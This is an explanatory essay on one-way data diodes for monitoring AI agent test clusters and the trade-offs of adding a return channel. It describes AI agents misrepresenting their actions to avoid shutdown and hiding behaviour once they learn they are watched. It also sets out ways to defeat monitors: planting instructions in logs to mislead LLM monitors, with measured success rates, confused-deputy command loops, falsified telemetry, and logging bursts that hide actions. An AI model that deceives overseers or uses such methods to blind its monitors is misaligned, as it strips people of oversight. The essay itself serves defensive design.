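# When better monitoring justifies giving up strict one-way isolation

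## One-way monitoring and the proposal to add a return channel

In one-way monitoring, records leave a computer system for inspection elsewhere, and nothing travels back. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use one-way links between networks of different classification, and nuclear power plants use them to shield their control systems. Recent work applies the idea to AI. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes one-way links in a design for data centres that would protect trained models from the most advanced state attackers. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends "silent monitoring" for tests of AI agents, AI models that act through software tools. The monitor collects records through a one-way channel, never queries the agent, and never writes its findings anywhere the agent can read them.

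A capable agent may notice that it is being watched, and then change its behaviour or hide what it can do. A one-way monitor gives the agent less to notice because it sends nothing. But it also cannot request a missing file or increase the detail in a log when something odd begins. The proposal is to add a return channel, accepting some added risk in order to catch more.

### The parts and their names

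Suppose a laboratory tests AI agents on a cluster of computers, where the agents write code, run commands and try to reach other machines on a simulated network. A separate monitoring room, with its own computers and staff, receives the agents' transcripts and records of the cluster's network traffic. The *monitored system* is the cluster, including the agents. The *monitor* is the room, meaning the people, software and machines that receive data about the monitored system and judge it. *Telemetry* is the transcripts, network records and any other logs and measurements that the monitored system sends to the monitor, and it always flows in that direction.

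According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a monitor can examine a system's inputs, outputs, chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and internal processing. The tools include filters, event loggers and anomaly detectors. In the monitoring room, several of them would run side by side while analysts read whatever they flag.

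*Strict one-way isolation* means that telemetry reaches the monitor and no signal of any kind passes from the monitor to the monitored system. A *return channel* is any path by which the monitor can send such a signal, from a single "received" message to a full login session from the monitoring room to the cluster. This includes a *stop line*, which can only halt or disconnect the monitored system. Silent monitoring, as *Safe AI Evaluation* describes it, is therefore not quite strict, because the monitor's findings can trigger a shutdown once the test meets certain stopping conditions. Under strict isolation, an analyst in the monitoring room can still telephone the staff who run the cluster, and they may decide to cut the power. This arrangement is still strict, though barely, because the staff make the decision and the monitor cannot operate the switch.

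### What a diode is made of

A *data diode* is a hardware link that can physically carry data in only one direction. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built one from parts anyone can order. An ordinary fibre-optic connection has two light paths, since each end has one port that transmits light and one that receives it. A diode has only one of these paths.

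In Story and den Besten's build, the sending computer plugs into a media converter, a small box that turns electrical Ethernet signals into light. The light leaves the converter's transmit port and enters a splitter, which divides it between two fibres. One fibre runs to the receive port of a second converter, which turns the light back into an electrical signal for the receiving computer. The other fibre loops back to the receive port of the first converter. This loop carries only light from the sender, so it gives the receiving computer no return path. Ethernet equipment negotiates a link before it transfers data, and without the loop the negotiation fails. No fibre runs from the second converter's transmit port, which Story and den Besten covered with electrical tape.

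The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. Commercial products come with proprietary software, but their vendors publish no reliability figures that a buyer could compare with the cheap version. For a test cluster, at least, the price of the hardware is a weak reason to give up isolation, and the link's functional limits are the greater drawback.

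Most network software needs replies from the other end. TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, requires acknowledgements, so it cannot run over a diode. Senders have to use UDP, which sends packets without waiting for a reply. Even the routine request for another computer's hardware address goes unanswered, so Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand. Because a receiver cannot request a lost packet again, their program, pydiode, sends every chunk of data twice and ends with a digest, a short fingerprint of the whole file that shows the receiver whether its copy is intact. With that much repetition, all their test transfers succeeded.

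To automate the trials, the researchers also ran an ordinary Ethernet cable between the two computers linked by the diode and connected both machines to the campus network. This was harmless on a test bench, but in a monitoring room that cable would undo the isolation even if the diode worked perfectly. A diode guarantees the direction of only one link, while strict one-way isolation depends on every link between the two rooms, including maintenance laptops and USB sticks that people carry between them.

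### Air gaps, firewalls and "outbound only"

An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection. It blocks telemetry too, so somebody has to carry the transcripts across on a drive. That is slow, and the drive may carry something back on its next trip. A diode lets the transcripts through as they are produced.

A *firewall* passes or blocks traffic according to rules. An administrator can write a rule that lets telemetry out of the cluster and lets nothing in, and while that rule holds, the firewall works much like a diode. But the rule is software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall can rewrite it, and an administrator can get it wrong. According to *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries for operators of industrial plant, the benefit of a diode is that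 no misconfiguration can accidentally switch two-way traffic back on.

The phrase "outbound only" is the most misleading of these phrases. An outbound connection is one that the inside machine *opens*, and once it is open, data can flow both ways. If the cluster uploads a log to the monitoring room over an ordinary web connection, the server's reply is data entering the cluster. Many firewalls track open connections and, as NCSC explains, admit the return traffic for an authorised request without a separate rule. So a cluster with every inbound port closed can still receive whatever an intruder in the monitoring room manages to put into those replies. NCSC still sensibly recommends outbound connections because they leave no open ports for an outsider to probe, but they don't make the flow one-way.

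*Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for monitoring AI agents, describes its observation interfaces as "logically one-way or read-only". The design is meant to deny the agents any authority over the monitor's policies, credentials and stored evidence. It still allows the monitor to send signals to the systems it observes, since reading from a system commonly means sending it a request first.

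A diode makes data travel in one direction but does not inspect it, so a transcript that an agent has written to crash or mislead the monitor's software gets through as easily as any other. Adding a second diode in the opposite direction breaks the isolation, however good the hardware, because it creates a return channel. NCSC calls it an "anti-pattern", a design to avoid, when an operator installs a diode in each direction and leaves software on the trusted side to process untrusted content and run the exchange.

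### Secrets flowing down, untrusted input flowing up

Two rules from the 1970s help specify what the diode protects. Both assign a level to each program and piece of data and restrict what a program may read and write.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out the first rule at MITRE, an American research corporation. In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, Bell (2005) dates his burst of security modelling to 1972–1975. Their rule protects secrecy by letting a program read data only at or below its own secrecy level and write data only at or above it. Secrets therefore cannot flow to a lower level, even through an untrusted program.

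K. J. Biba set out the second rule in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). It protects integrity, roughly the assurance that a system still behaves as its makers intended and that nobody has tampered with it. Biba's strict policy, which reverses both halves of the secrecy rule, lets a program read only at or above its own integrity level and write only at or below it, so untrusted input cannot flow up. Biba also proved that a chain of programs cannot get around this, because the integrity level of the data stays the same or falls at each step.

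Now label the two rooms. The monitor holds things the agents should not learn, such as the detection rules, the thresholds that set off an alarm and the findings so far, so its secrecy level is the higher one. People rely on its judgement, which suggests that its integrity level should be higher too. The rules then give these verdicts:

| Flow | Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | Biba (integrity) |
|---|---|---|
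| Telemetry, from cluster to monitor | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Return signal, from monitor to cluster | Forbidden | Allowed |

Together, the rules forbid all traffic. Ray (2018), in lecture notes from Colorado State University, explains that in general, if one label serves for both secrecy and integrity, the two models conflict and no information can move between levels. Ray's remedy is to label the two properties separately. Separate labels don't resolve the conflict here, because the monitor arguably belongs at the higher level for both properties, so some compromise is still needed.

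A telemetry diode enforces Bell-LaPadula, which protects the monitor's secrets. But the monitor still violates Biba's rule, because its input comes from the least trusted machines in the building. The ring policy, a looser alternative in Biba's report, fits this situation rather well. It lets a program read data of any integrity level but makes the program responsible for checking that data. The monitoring software therefore has to treat every transcript as a possible attack. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* similarly warns that separating a monitor from the AI agents it watches does not make it immune to adversarial input.

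In a power station the same wiring can satisfy both rules. Engineers there rank the plant's controls above the office network that reads the plant's data, and a diode pointing outwards keeps the office's less trusted input away from the controls. The AI cluster gets some of this protection as well. The agents may be untrustworthy, but the machines that confine them still need shielding from a monitoring room that an intruder has taken over. An operator who opens a return path therefore puts two things at risk. The monitor's secrets can leak to the agents, and whoever controls the monitor can reach the cluster. (Secrets that leave the cluster inside the telemetry are another matter; the diode does nothing to hold those back.)

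### The exchange, and the argument for making it

*Monitoring coverage* is the share of harmful episodes that the monitor detects in time to act on them. Suppose the agents in the cluster produce 20 harmful episodes in a year. The analysts notice 14, but two of those only after the damage is done, so coverage is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Suppose also that a return channel would let the analysts ask for more detail and raise the number detected in time to 16, or 80%. Better software and a second reader for each transcript could instead raise it to 15, or 75%. That 75% is the *best one-way alternative*, the highest coverage obtainable by improving the monitor without adding a return channel. The channel's benefit is the gain over this alternative, which is five percentage points rather than 20.

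Those five points must be weighed against a larger *attack surface*, the set of places where an adversary can try to enter a system, influence it or extract data from it. How much one more such place matters depends on the *threat model*, a statement of who the adversary is, what it can do and what it wants. A login session from the monitoring room is a modest worry if the adversary is a clumsy agent, but a grave one if it is an intelligence service that already controls a computer in that room. Some of the added surface is also hard to see, such as a *covert channel*, a path that carries information its designers did not intend it to carry. For instance, if the monitor acknowledges each file it receives, malicious software in the room could encode a message by delaying some acknowledgements and not others.

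The question is when a return channel prevents more harm, through detections the best one-way alternative would miss, than it makes possible. NCSC asks plant operators to make a similar assessment before they add any connection, in a written business case that covers the need for the link, its benefit, the risk they will tolerate, the likely impact of a compromise and the senior person accountable for it. NCSC leans towards isolation by default, since it also advises that monitoring systems should observe and analyse but have no direct control over the plant.

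SecurityWeek's *Data Diodes*, an undated opinion column about the electricity industry, had already made the opposite case. It argued that diodes limit the visibility defenders need against targeted attacks, because most methods of collecting logs depend on two-way protocols. The columnist preferred a well-managed firewall. Two of the column's claims are now less convincing. It put the limit for a UDP message at just under 1,500 bytes, too small for many Windows log entries, whereas Story and den Besten sent messages of 65,507 bytes through their $70 diode. The columnist also could not recall a firewall exploit that let an outsider into a protected zone, but that offers little reassurance now that, as Story and den Besten point out, AI is speeding up the discovery of unknown software flaws. The column's central complaint still holds, because an undetected attack is also a security failure.

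Put step by step and applied to the AI cluster, the argument for relaxing isolation goes like this:

1. Behind a diode, the monitor misses some harmful episodes, or notices them too late, because it cannot send anything to the monitored system.
2. With a return channel, the monitor would catch more harmful episodes in time than it catches now.
3. No improvement that keeps the isolation strict would catch as many.
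4. The operator can limit what an adversary could do through the channel, and can estimate the harm that remains possible.
5. That remaining harm is smaller than the harm that the extra detections would prevent.
6. Therefore the operator should add the return channel.

The SecurityWeek column argues at length for something like premise 1 and takes premise 4 nearly for granted. Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but in the invented numbers above it accounts for the difference between twenty points and five. An operator who doubts premise 4 might settle for a narrower channel, such as a stop line, or for *break-glass access*, which is emergency access that bypasses normal controls and raises an alarm when used.

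Premise 2 may not be the safest of the five, although it looks that way. A return channel can lower coverage as well as raise it, because agents that learn from the returned findings that they are being watched may start to hide what they previously did openly. The Singapore Consensus warns of a related effect in training, where developers who optimise an AI system against a monitor's outputs risk making that monitor less reliable.

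## Which threats one-way isolation stops

A diode between the cluster and the monitoring room gives three protections, one of which is to keep the agents from learning what the analysts have found. People tend to treat the three as one because a single device supplies them all. A return channel can destroy one protection and leave another almost intact, so an operator considering such a channel needs to know which protection the deployment relies on.

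### Three protections from one fibre

The most familiar protection, *no route through the monitor*, is that outsiders cannot use the monitor to command the monitored system. A monitoring room often has connections that a test cluster lacks, such as dashboards that staff open from home or a supplier's remote support line. An intruder who gets in through one of these cannot send anything over the monitoring link to the cluster, because the link only carries data out of the cluster. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) makes this case for the electricity industry, where SCADA systems (the software that supervises and controls industrial equipment) have to share data with newer networks. A compromised machine on one of those networks cannot send false commands through a diode to the equipment in the field.

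*No feedback* means that the monitored system cannot learn what the monitor has noticed. This matters even if everyone doing the monitoring is honest, because they can reveal their findings unintentionally. A request for a particular file shows an agent which file looked suspicious, and even the timing of an acknowledgement can carry information. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from four other countries, warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. This would be easier if the agent knew what the monitor had noticed. A diode hides the findings, but an agent can still guess from the logging software on its machine that someone is monitoring it.

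*No orders from a compromised monitor* covers the case in which the monitor itself has become the adversary, perhaps through a malicious software update. While the diode is in place, this protection hardly differs from blocking outsiders, but the difference matters once someone opens a return channel. Suppose the cluster accepts commands from the monitoring room only if they carry a valid cryptographic signature. This still blocks outsiders who lack the key, but it doesn't preserve the other two protections. A compromised monitor has the key, so the cluster accepts its orders, and agents can infer something about what the monitor has seen even from an uncompromised monitor's orders.

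The diode physically allows data to flow only one way, so even an attacker who controls every computer in the monitoring room cannot send the detection rules to the agents over that link.

### Hostile content in the telemetry

A diode delivers hostile text along with everything else, and logs can contain a lot of it because they record what other people typed. In the cloud storage examples in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), whoever makes a request chooses the file names, the search terms and the label that identifies the requesting software, and an accurate log records them word for word. Decoys, fake resources that defenders set up to attract intruders, increase the exposure because an intruder can write on a decoy expecting a defender to read it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to. An AI monitor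 that reads an agent's transcript is even more exposed, because the agent has written most of the transcript, whereas a visitor controls only a few fields in an ordinary web log.

Hostile content can target the ordinary software that unpacks each record, which a malformed record may crash or take over. For the strictest kind of link between networks, NCSC recommends having hardware check the structure of untrusted content before any software on the trusted side handles it. It also recommends accepting only data that match an expected form, and decoding anything nested inside a field so that the check covers that too. This works well for a temperature reading but is much less useful for a transcript, because the free text is what the analysts need to read.

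A language model that reads the logs is another target. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether instructions hidden in log entries could mislead such a model. They generated synthetic security log entries, planted misleading text in the malicious ones, and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now several generations old, to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The model had no tools, so the worst it could do was give bad advice. The researchers tried four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence on each task, with 120 malicious entries in every combination.

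Crude instructions to disregard the task never got a malicious entry classified as harmless. With no defence, one kind of subtler text led the model to label 68% of malicious entries harmless, and another spoiled 96% of the summaries, mostly by getting the model to leave out the attack or play it down. Averaged over all the combinations, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence, which restricted the model to a few fixed answers. A newer model might well do better, and real logs are messier than synthetic ones, so these percentages aren't reliable estimates for a monitor in 2026. The result does show that an attacker's text can make a model miss an attack even when the model has no tools.

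The lack of feedback helps against attackers who watch the model's reactions and refine their text, a threat Pandey and Bhujang did not study. An agent behind a diode can plant text in its transcript but never sees whether it worked. Guesses made without feedback can be badly wrong. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, built from earlier published findings, predicted that crude overrides would get 92% of malicious entries through an undefended classifier, but the true figure was zero. However, an agent that knows which model reads its transcripts may be able to practise on a copy, so the operator has a good reason to keep the monitor's model secret.

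### Why a captured monitor can still be harmless to the cluster

Suppose the planted text works, and the language model in the monitoring room now does whatever the agents' transcripts tell it to. It can report that all is well, and it may be able to alter the records stored in the room. If it has an internet connection, it can send the transcripts to somebody outside, and if it has a return channel, it can send commands to the cluster. The diode stops only the commands to the cluster. Stopping the model from sending transcripts outside requires separately cutting the monitoring room's outward connections.

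That leaves a monitor that cannot be trusted to notice anything, which is arguably worse than having no monitor, since the staff believe they have one. But the damage is at most a complete loss of monitoring. The controls on the cluster stay as they were, because the agents cannot use the monitor's authority to loosen them.

The same attack is more dangerous when the reader can act on what it reads. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. An outsider with no login triggered errors whose log entries suggested a plausible but false cause and a harmful repair. In 180 trials across three test applications, two kinds of agent and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), the agent chose the attacker's repair 90% of the time. GPT-4.1, the more advanced model, was somewhat more resistant, but even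 with the more elaborate agent it chose the attacker's repair in 82% of trials. If a live system carried out its agent's advice, an outsider who could only write to a log would be able to change the software on the servers.

With a return channel, the AI cluster would contain the same loop. Agents write telemetry that steers the monitor, and the monitor sends commands that the cluster executes because they come from a trusted source. Security engineers call a monitor in this position a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them.

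Filters can weaken the loop. Pasquini and colleagues built one that blocked their own attacks without harming the agents' normal work. It relies on the predictable structure of server telemetry, in which user text plays little part, so it would not transfer easily to transcripts. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) instead limits its log-reading model to a fixed list of actions, and ordinary software checks each part of the model's choice before turning it into a command. A filter in front of the model caught 94.5% of planted instructions in the design's own test set, up from 25%. If every attempt had an independent 5.5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 attempts would get through about two times in three (1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.68), though the list of actions would still limit what it could do. A narrow channel with these safeguards is far better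 than an open session, but it doesn't set a hard limit as a diode does.

Even with the diode in place and no internet connection, an attack can still reach the cluster by telephone. A deceived monitor can mislead an analyst, who then phones the cluster's staff and asks them to change something. In the trials by Pasquini and colleagues, the agents often added real details of the system to the false diagnosis they had accepted, which would make it more convincing to a human reader. The staff should therefore check any such request against their own screens, at least when it would loosen a control.

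### Leaks, forgeries and gaps

The diode also lets secrets out. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that routine telemetry shows when people use a system, where its workloads run and how many resources it consumes. Transcripts may also contain passwords or proprietary code. An agent could leak data from the cluster by writing it into its log, though somebody would have to collect it at the other end.

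GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's information security manual, says that one-way links make it difficult for an attacker to use the same path both to launch an attack and to extract information. A thief would have to find another way into the cluster, but could then send data out over the telemetry link. The manual advises agencies to monitor the volume of data crossing a diode, because a sudden change may be a sign of malicious activity. A patient agent could stay within the usual volume, so limiting what the telemetry contains is a better defence, although it leaves analysts with less evidence.

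Telemetry can also be false or fail to arrive. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An adversary reports false failures for a sound library and false successes for a malicious one, and the agent begins to recommend the malicious one. The suggested check is to compare the events the sender emitted with those the receiver got. This exposes tampering in transit, but not cases where the sender's original data was false, because the two counts will match. For those cases, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends comparing different signals and taking independent measurements. In the test cluster, a device that copies network traffic and a meter on the power supply could each send data to the diode without passing it through any machine the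 agents can write to. ASD's ACSC likewise recommends confining agents where they cannot write to the logs.

Over a diode, unlike an ordinary link, the monitor cannot request missing records again. Story and den Besten found that 99.99% of the packet loss they measured happened because the receiving program could not keep up. An agent might exploit this by triggering a burst of logging to hide what it did next. The monitor would probably detect that records were missing but could not recover them. Nobody seems to have tested this attack against an AI monitor, and faster receiving software combined with repeated transmission would make it harder.

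### Five adversaries

The value of these protections depends on who is attacking. The table assumes that the diode carries telemetry out of the cluster and that no other network link joins the two rooms.

| Adversary | What the diode adds | What a return channel would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Closes the route from the monitoring room to the cluster. Irrelevant if the intruder has another way into the cluster. | Whoever takes over the monitor can reach the cluster, within the limits of what the channel carries. |
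| Compromised monitoring supplier | A malicious update can blind the monitor or copy its records, but cannot act on the cluster. | The supplier's code can send orders that look legitimate, using the monitor's own keys. |
| Human insider | An analyst in the monitoring room cannot alter the cluster or tip off the agents over the network. Little help against someone who can enter both rooms. | One corrupt analyst could do either from a desk, unless commands need a second person's approval. |
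| AI system acting against instructions | The agents get no feedback on what the monitor caught, and cannot use a deceived monitor to act for them. | Each query or intervention teaches the agents something, and a deceived monitor can send commands on their behalf. |
| Honest error | A wrong setting cannot reopen the path, and a mistaken command goes nowhere. | A bad query, a faulty update or a false alarm can disturb or halt the cluster. |

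The diode helps most against a compromised supplier, because the supplier's software is already inside the monitoring room with staff approval, so passwords or firewalls that control entry will not stop it. Such compromises have happened before. The diode is nearly as effective against the AI system, though agents can still falsify their telemetry.

One-way isolation protects only partly against insiders. In an example from ASD's ACSC, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. A diode would not stop the deletion, but copies already sent to the monitoring room would survive, because nobody on the cluster's side could log in there over a one-way link and erase them. An insider who worked in the monitoring room could still destroy those copies.

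A return channel can also turn the monitor into an administrator's machine. NCSC's rule is that staff should trust the machine they use to administer a system at least as much as the system itself. The rule does not apply to a monitor that only listens, but it does apply to one with a login session on the cluster. That level of trust is hard to justify for a machine that spends all day reading text from the agents it is supposed to control. This is a strong argument against open sessions. It is much weaker against a stop line, because a compromised monitor could use the line to shut the cluster down but not to reconfigure it.

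### Where strictness hardly matters, and where it is decisive

Suppose the laboratory has put a good diode between the two rooms, but the cluster's administrators log in to the cluster from the office laptops on which they read email. NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns* calls this problem "management bypass": the defences on the main network are sound, but an attacker can go around them through the connections that administrators use. A compromised monitor perhaps still can't command the cluster directly, but an intruder needs only one infected laptop to do so. The analysts also file anything odd they find in an issue tracker that the agents can search as part of their work, so the agents can read the monitor's findings in plain English.

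Strict one-way isolation adds almost no protection there. A stop line from the monitoring room would hardly enlarge the attack surface, and refusing it would give up some ability to act on detections. The laboratory should fix the laptops and the tracker first, but if it can't, the diode is a poor reason to turn down a modest return channel.

Suppose a cluster has no internet connection, administrators work at consoles inside the room, and new software arrives on drives that staff have checked. The cluster's only connection to the monitoring room is the diode, which carries telemetry out. The monitoring software's vendor then ships an update containing malicious code, and staff unknowingly install it, giving the attacker control of every computer in the monitoring room. The attacker can hide the agents' misbehaviour from the analysts and steal any transcripts that reach the room, but cannot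 switch off the controls that confine the agents or open a session to copy the trained model.

If the laboratory had given its monitor a login session on the cluster, the same update would have compromised the cluster too. With the diode, the staff can rebuild the monitoring room on clean machines and know that the attacker sent nothing to the cluster across that link. They would have to suspect every machine in the cluster, and every test result it had produced since the update, if the monitor had used a login session.

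### Letting auditors watch a data centre

The cluster and the monitoring room have so far belonged to the same laboratory. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using diodes between parties that do not fully trust each other. It calls for independent auditors to verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims, and describes four levels of assurance, the top two of which require continuous monitoring. A diode could support this monitoring by sending a small, steady flow of information out of a company's data centre. Both sides would agree on the contents beforehand, and might use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system does only what its specification allows. The auditors could then check, for example, that the data centre was still running an audited model and not training an unaudited one, without being able to send malicious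 commands into it.

The proposal relies chiefly on the protection against orders from a compromised monitor. The auditor is the monitor here, so the company can let the auditor watch without trusting its software, staff or suppliers. An intruder who broke into the auditor's network couldn't get through the diode to the company either. Keeping findings secret matters much less to the proposal, since Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors in an audit. The promise that no further confidential information is at risk depends on the agreed contents of the flow, because a diode alone would let out trade secrets as readily as anything else.

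The harder problem for the auditor is knowing whether the data is true. A company that wanted to hide a training run would have good reason to send false, reassuring numbers through the diode. Brundage and colleagues accept that completeness is a serious difficulty, since somebody can disable a safety feature or carry a trained model out on a USB stick and leave little trace. They recommend that independent teams try to fool the monitoring equipment, and they regard the two highest levels of assurance as not yet feasible. They also mention a low-tech alternative that American regulators already use in nuclear power plants, which is to have auditors work inside the company with at least an ordinary employee's access to information. Those auditors can ask questions when a number looks wrong, which they couldn't do through a diode.

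## What a monitor misses when it cannot send anything back

A diode's protections reduce monitoring coverage somewhat. In the invented laboratory with 20 harmful episodes a year, the analysts noticed 12 in time. Some of the other eight would have got past a monitor with a full login session too, so the diode isn't responsible for all of them. Following a single episode from the cluster to an analyst's screen helps show which ones it is responsible for.

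Five things have to go right. The cluster has to record the episode in enough detail, the record has to arrive, its contents have to be true, an analyst has to recognise what it shows, and all this has to happen early enough for somebody to act. If each share counts only the episodes that survived the stage before, monitoring coverage is the product:

coverage = recorded × arrived × true × recognised × in time

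Multiplying five invented values, 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.83 × 0.86, gives the laboratory's 60% coverage. A strict one-way link can lower every factor, because the monitor cannot change what the cluster records, request a lost packet again, challenge a machine to prove that its telemetry is genuine, ask about an odd record, or intervene. Some factors are more worth improving than others. Raising delivery from 0.99 to 1 would add less than one percentage point to coverage, while raising the recognised share from 0.83 to 0.93 would add about seven.

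Nobody can calculate these shares from the monitor's log of detections, because the log doesn't include the episodes it missed. One way to estimate them is for the cluster's staff to stage harmless imitations of harmful episodes and count how many the analysts report.

### Records lost in transit

Story and den Besten measured transit loss on their $70 diode by sending a gigabit of random data through it and comparing digests of the data sent and received. They repeated this 10,000 times for each combination of program and settings. Netcat, a standard utility that sends data over a network with no protection against loss, completed 93.89% of its transfers.

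To find out where packets went missing, the researchers wrote a minimal program that could log a digest of every packet at both ends. They used it to trace 99.99% of the loss to a slow receiving program. An arriving packet waits in a small area of memory, called a buffer, until the receiving program collects it. While the program is busy writing out earlier data, the buffer fills up and the operating system discards the packets that arrive next. Linux's default buffer holds only about three of the largest packets.

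The remedy was mostly a better receiver. When one part of the program only collected packets and another wrote them out, all 10,000 transfers succeeded at 500 megabits a second. Slowing the sender was no substitute, because with a receiver that did both jobs in turn, only 32.62% of transfers succeeded at that speed, compared with 99.61% with no speed limit.

Ten thousand successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, by the usual 95% bound. A cluster sending telemetry at a steady 100 megabits a second would send 8,640 gigabits a day, so the tests cannot rule out two or three spoiled gigabits daily. The receiver therefore needs some way to notice a loss.

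*Sequence numbers* let the receiver detect most losses. If packets 41, 42 and 44 arrive, then 43 is missing. They don't reveal a loss at the end of a stream, however, because no later number follows. A *heartbeat* makes such a loss detectable. It is a short message that the sender transmits at fixed intervals, even when it has nothing to report, and it includes the number of the latest record. Without a heartbeat, analysts can't tell a quiet cluster from a broken link. In one of Story and den Besten's trials, the receiving half of UDPcast, an open-source transfer program, was still waiting hours later, apparently because it had missed the opening packet.

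Repetition and *forward error correction* both reveal the gap and repair it. In the simplest kind of forward error correction, the sender follows packets A and B with a third that combines them bit by bit, so the receiver can reconstruct any one of the three from the other two. Practical codes use larger groups. UDPcast, for example, can add 32 spare packets to every 128 packets of data.

Both methods fail when the data and its spare are lost together, and the losses came in clusters. On the Macs, overflowing buffers dropped runs of 13 to 80 adjacent packets. A rarer kind of loss on Linux, which the researchers could not explain, took up to 109 packets at or near the same spot. A spare copy therefore has to be sent some distance behind the original. By default, Pydiode sends 100 packets and then the same 100 again, so losing up to 100 packets in a row never removes both copies of any packet.

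These are some of the Linux results. Lidi is another open-source program that uses forward error correction.

| Program | Protection against loss | Transfers completed | Average time for one gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | None | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 32 spare packets per 128, limited to 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 2% spare data (the default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
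| lidi | 50% spare data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | None | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode | Every chunk sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

Pydiode was also reliable without repetition when limited to 500 megabits a second, but the transfer then took 2.54 seconds, slightly longer than sending everything twice at full speed. An operator can avoid almost all of this loss with free software and some spare bandwidth, so transit loss alone is a poor reason to add a return channel.

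### What acknowledgements would add

A link's *capacity* is the highest rate at which a sender can transmit over it while keeping the chance of error as small as anyone likes. A link is *memoryless* if noise affects each symbol independently of the ones before. The capacity of a memoryless link stays the same even if the sender sees exactly what the receiver has received, as the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channel coding with feedback* explain. The theory goes back to 1956, when Claude Shannon studied this kind of feedback. The result may surprise readers used to TCP, which depends on acknowledgements for its reliability.

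The proof relies on the fact that each symbol adds, on average, at most C bits to the receiver's information about the message, where C is the capacity. This holds however the sender uses the feedback to choose the symbol. After n symbols, the receiver has therefore gained at most nC bits on average, the same limit as without feedback.

Suppose a link loses each packet with 1% probability. With acknowledgements, the sender can repeat each packet until it gets through, so delivering 1,000 packets takes about 1,010 transmissions on average (1,000 ÷ 0.99). Without acknowledgements, a good error-correcting code over a long enough block needs only slightly more.

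Feedback also allows much shorter codes. On a link that flips 11% of its bits, a sender needs blocks of about 3,000 bits to reach 90% of capacity without feedback, and about 200 with it. That difference matters little for telemetry, because 3,000 bits take six millionths of a second to send at 500 megabits a second. Shannon also found links on which feedback raises the rate at which data can be sent with no chance of error, in one case from 1 bit per symbol to about 1.32, but a monitoring room can tolerate a very small chance of error.

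The theorem is hard to apply here because clustered loss is not memoryless. *The Capacity of the Gaussian Channel with Feedback* (Bell Labs, 1970) proved that feedback can at most double the capacity of one type of link whose noise has memory, but that limit doesn't carry over to a diode, whose noise is different. The no-gain result does extend to links with memory if the sender can work out the link's state from what it has already sent. On a diode, the state that matters is how full the receiver's buffer is, which depends partly on what else the receiving computer is doing. The sender could use acknowledgements to learn when to pause.

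A larger buffer can prevent nearly as many failed transfers as acknowledgements would. When Story and den Besten raised the Linux buffer from 213 kilobytes to 8.4 megabytes, only 4 of 120,000 transfers failed, even without error correction. Acknowledgements would also leak information about the monitor, which the next section discusses.

### Recording settings that have gone stale

Even if every log reaches the monitor, it can't show evidence that the cluster never recorded. Somebody decides what to log before the agents start work, based on the misbehaviour people expect at the time. The log might include each command but not its output, or the destination of each network connection but not its contents. If the agents later get a new tool, or start passing messages to each other in file names, the log may lack the details an analyst needs. With a return channel, the analyst could start logging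 those details within minutes.

Without a return channel, the simplest fix is to record everything, if the link and the storage can handle it. Alternatively, software inside the cluster can record more detail when a preset condition is met, such as a connection to an unfamiliar machine. This works better if the cluster always keeps a full record of the last hour and deletes it only if the condition wasn't met, because evidence from just before the trigger then survives. Because the rule sits close to the agents, they may learn to avoid triggering it, so it ought to run on separate hardware that they can't read.

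The analysts can also phone the cluster's staff and ask them to change the settings, but this is slower. These workarounds still miss surprising behaviour that no rule covers if the evidence disappears before anyone calls.

### Choosing the next question

Suppose the settings are sensible, and an analyst reads that an agent copied a file at three in the morning. The analyst will want to know what was in the file and which other agents opened it. Because a diode blocks queries to the monitored system, the analyst can find out only if the system sends that information unprompted.

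Statisticians have a theory of how much it helps to choose questions along the way. Abraham Wald's earlier theory of sequential testing let an investigator stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough, but fixed the type of observation in advance. Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted in 1992) added the choice of what to observe next. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the setting as a finite set of possible states of the world, split between two hypotheses, and a finite list of experiments. The investigator chooses experiments based on earlier results, then stops and decides between the hypotheses. For the cluster, the hypotheses could be that a session is harmless or harmful, and each experiment could be a request for one kind of record.

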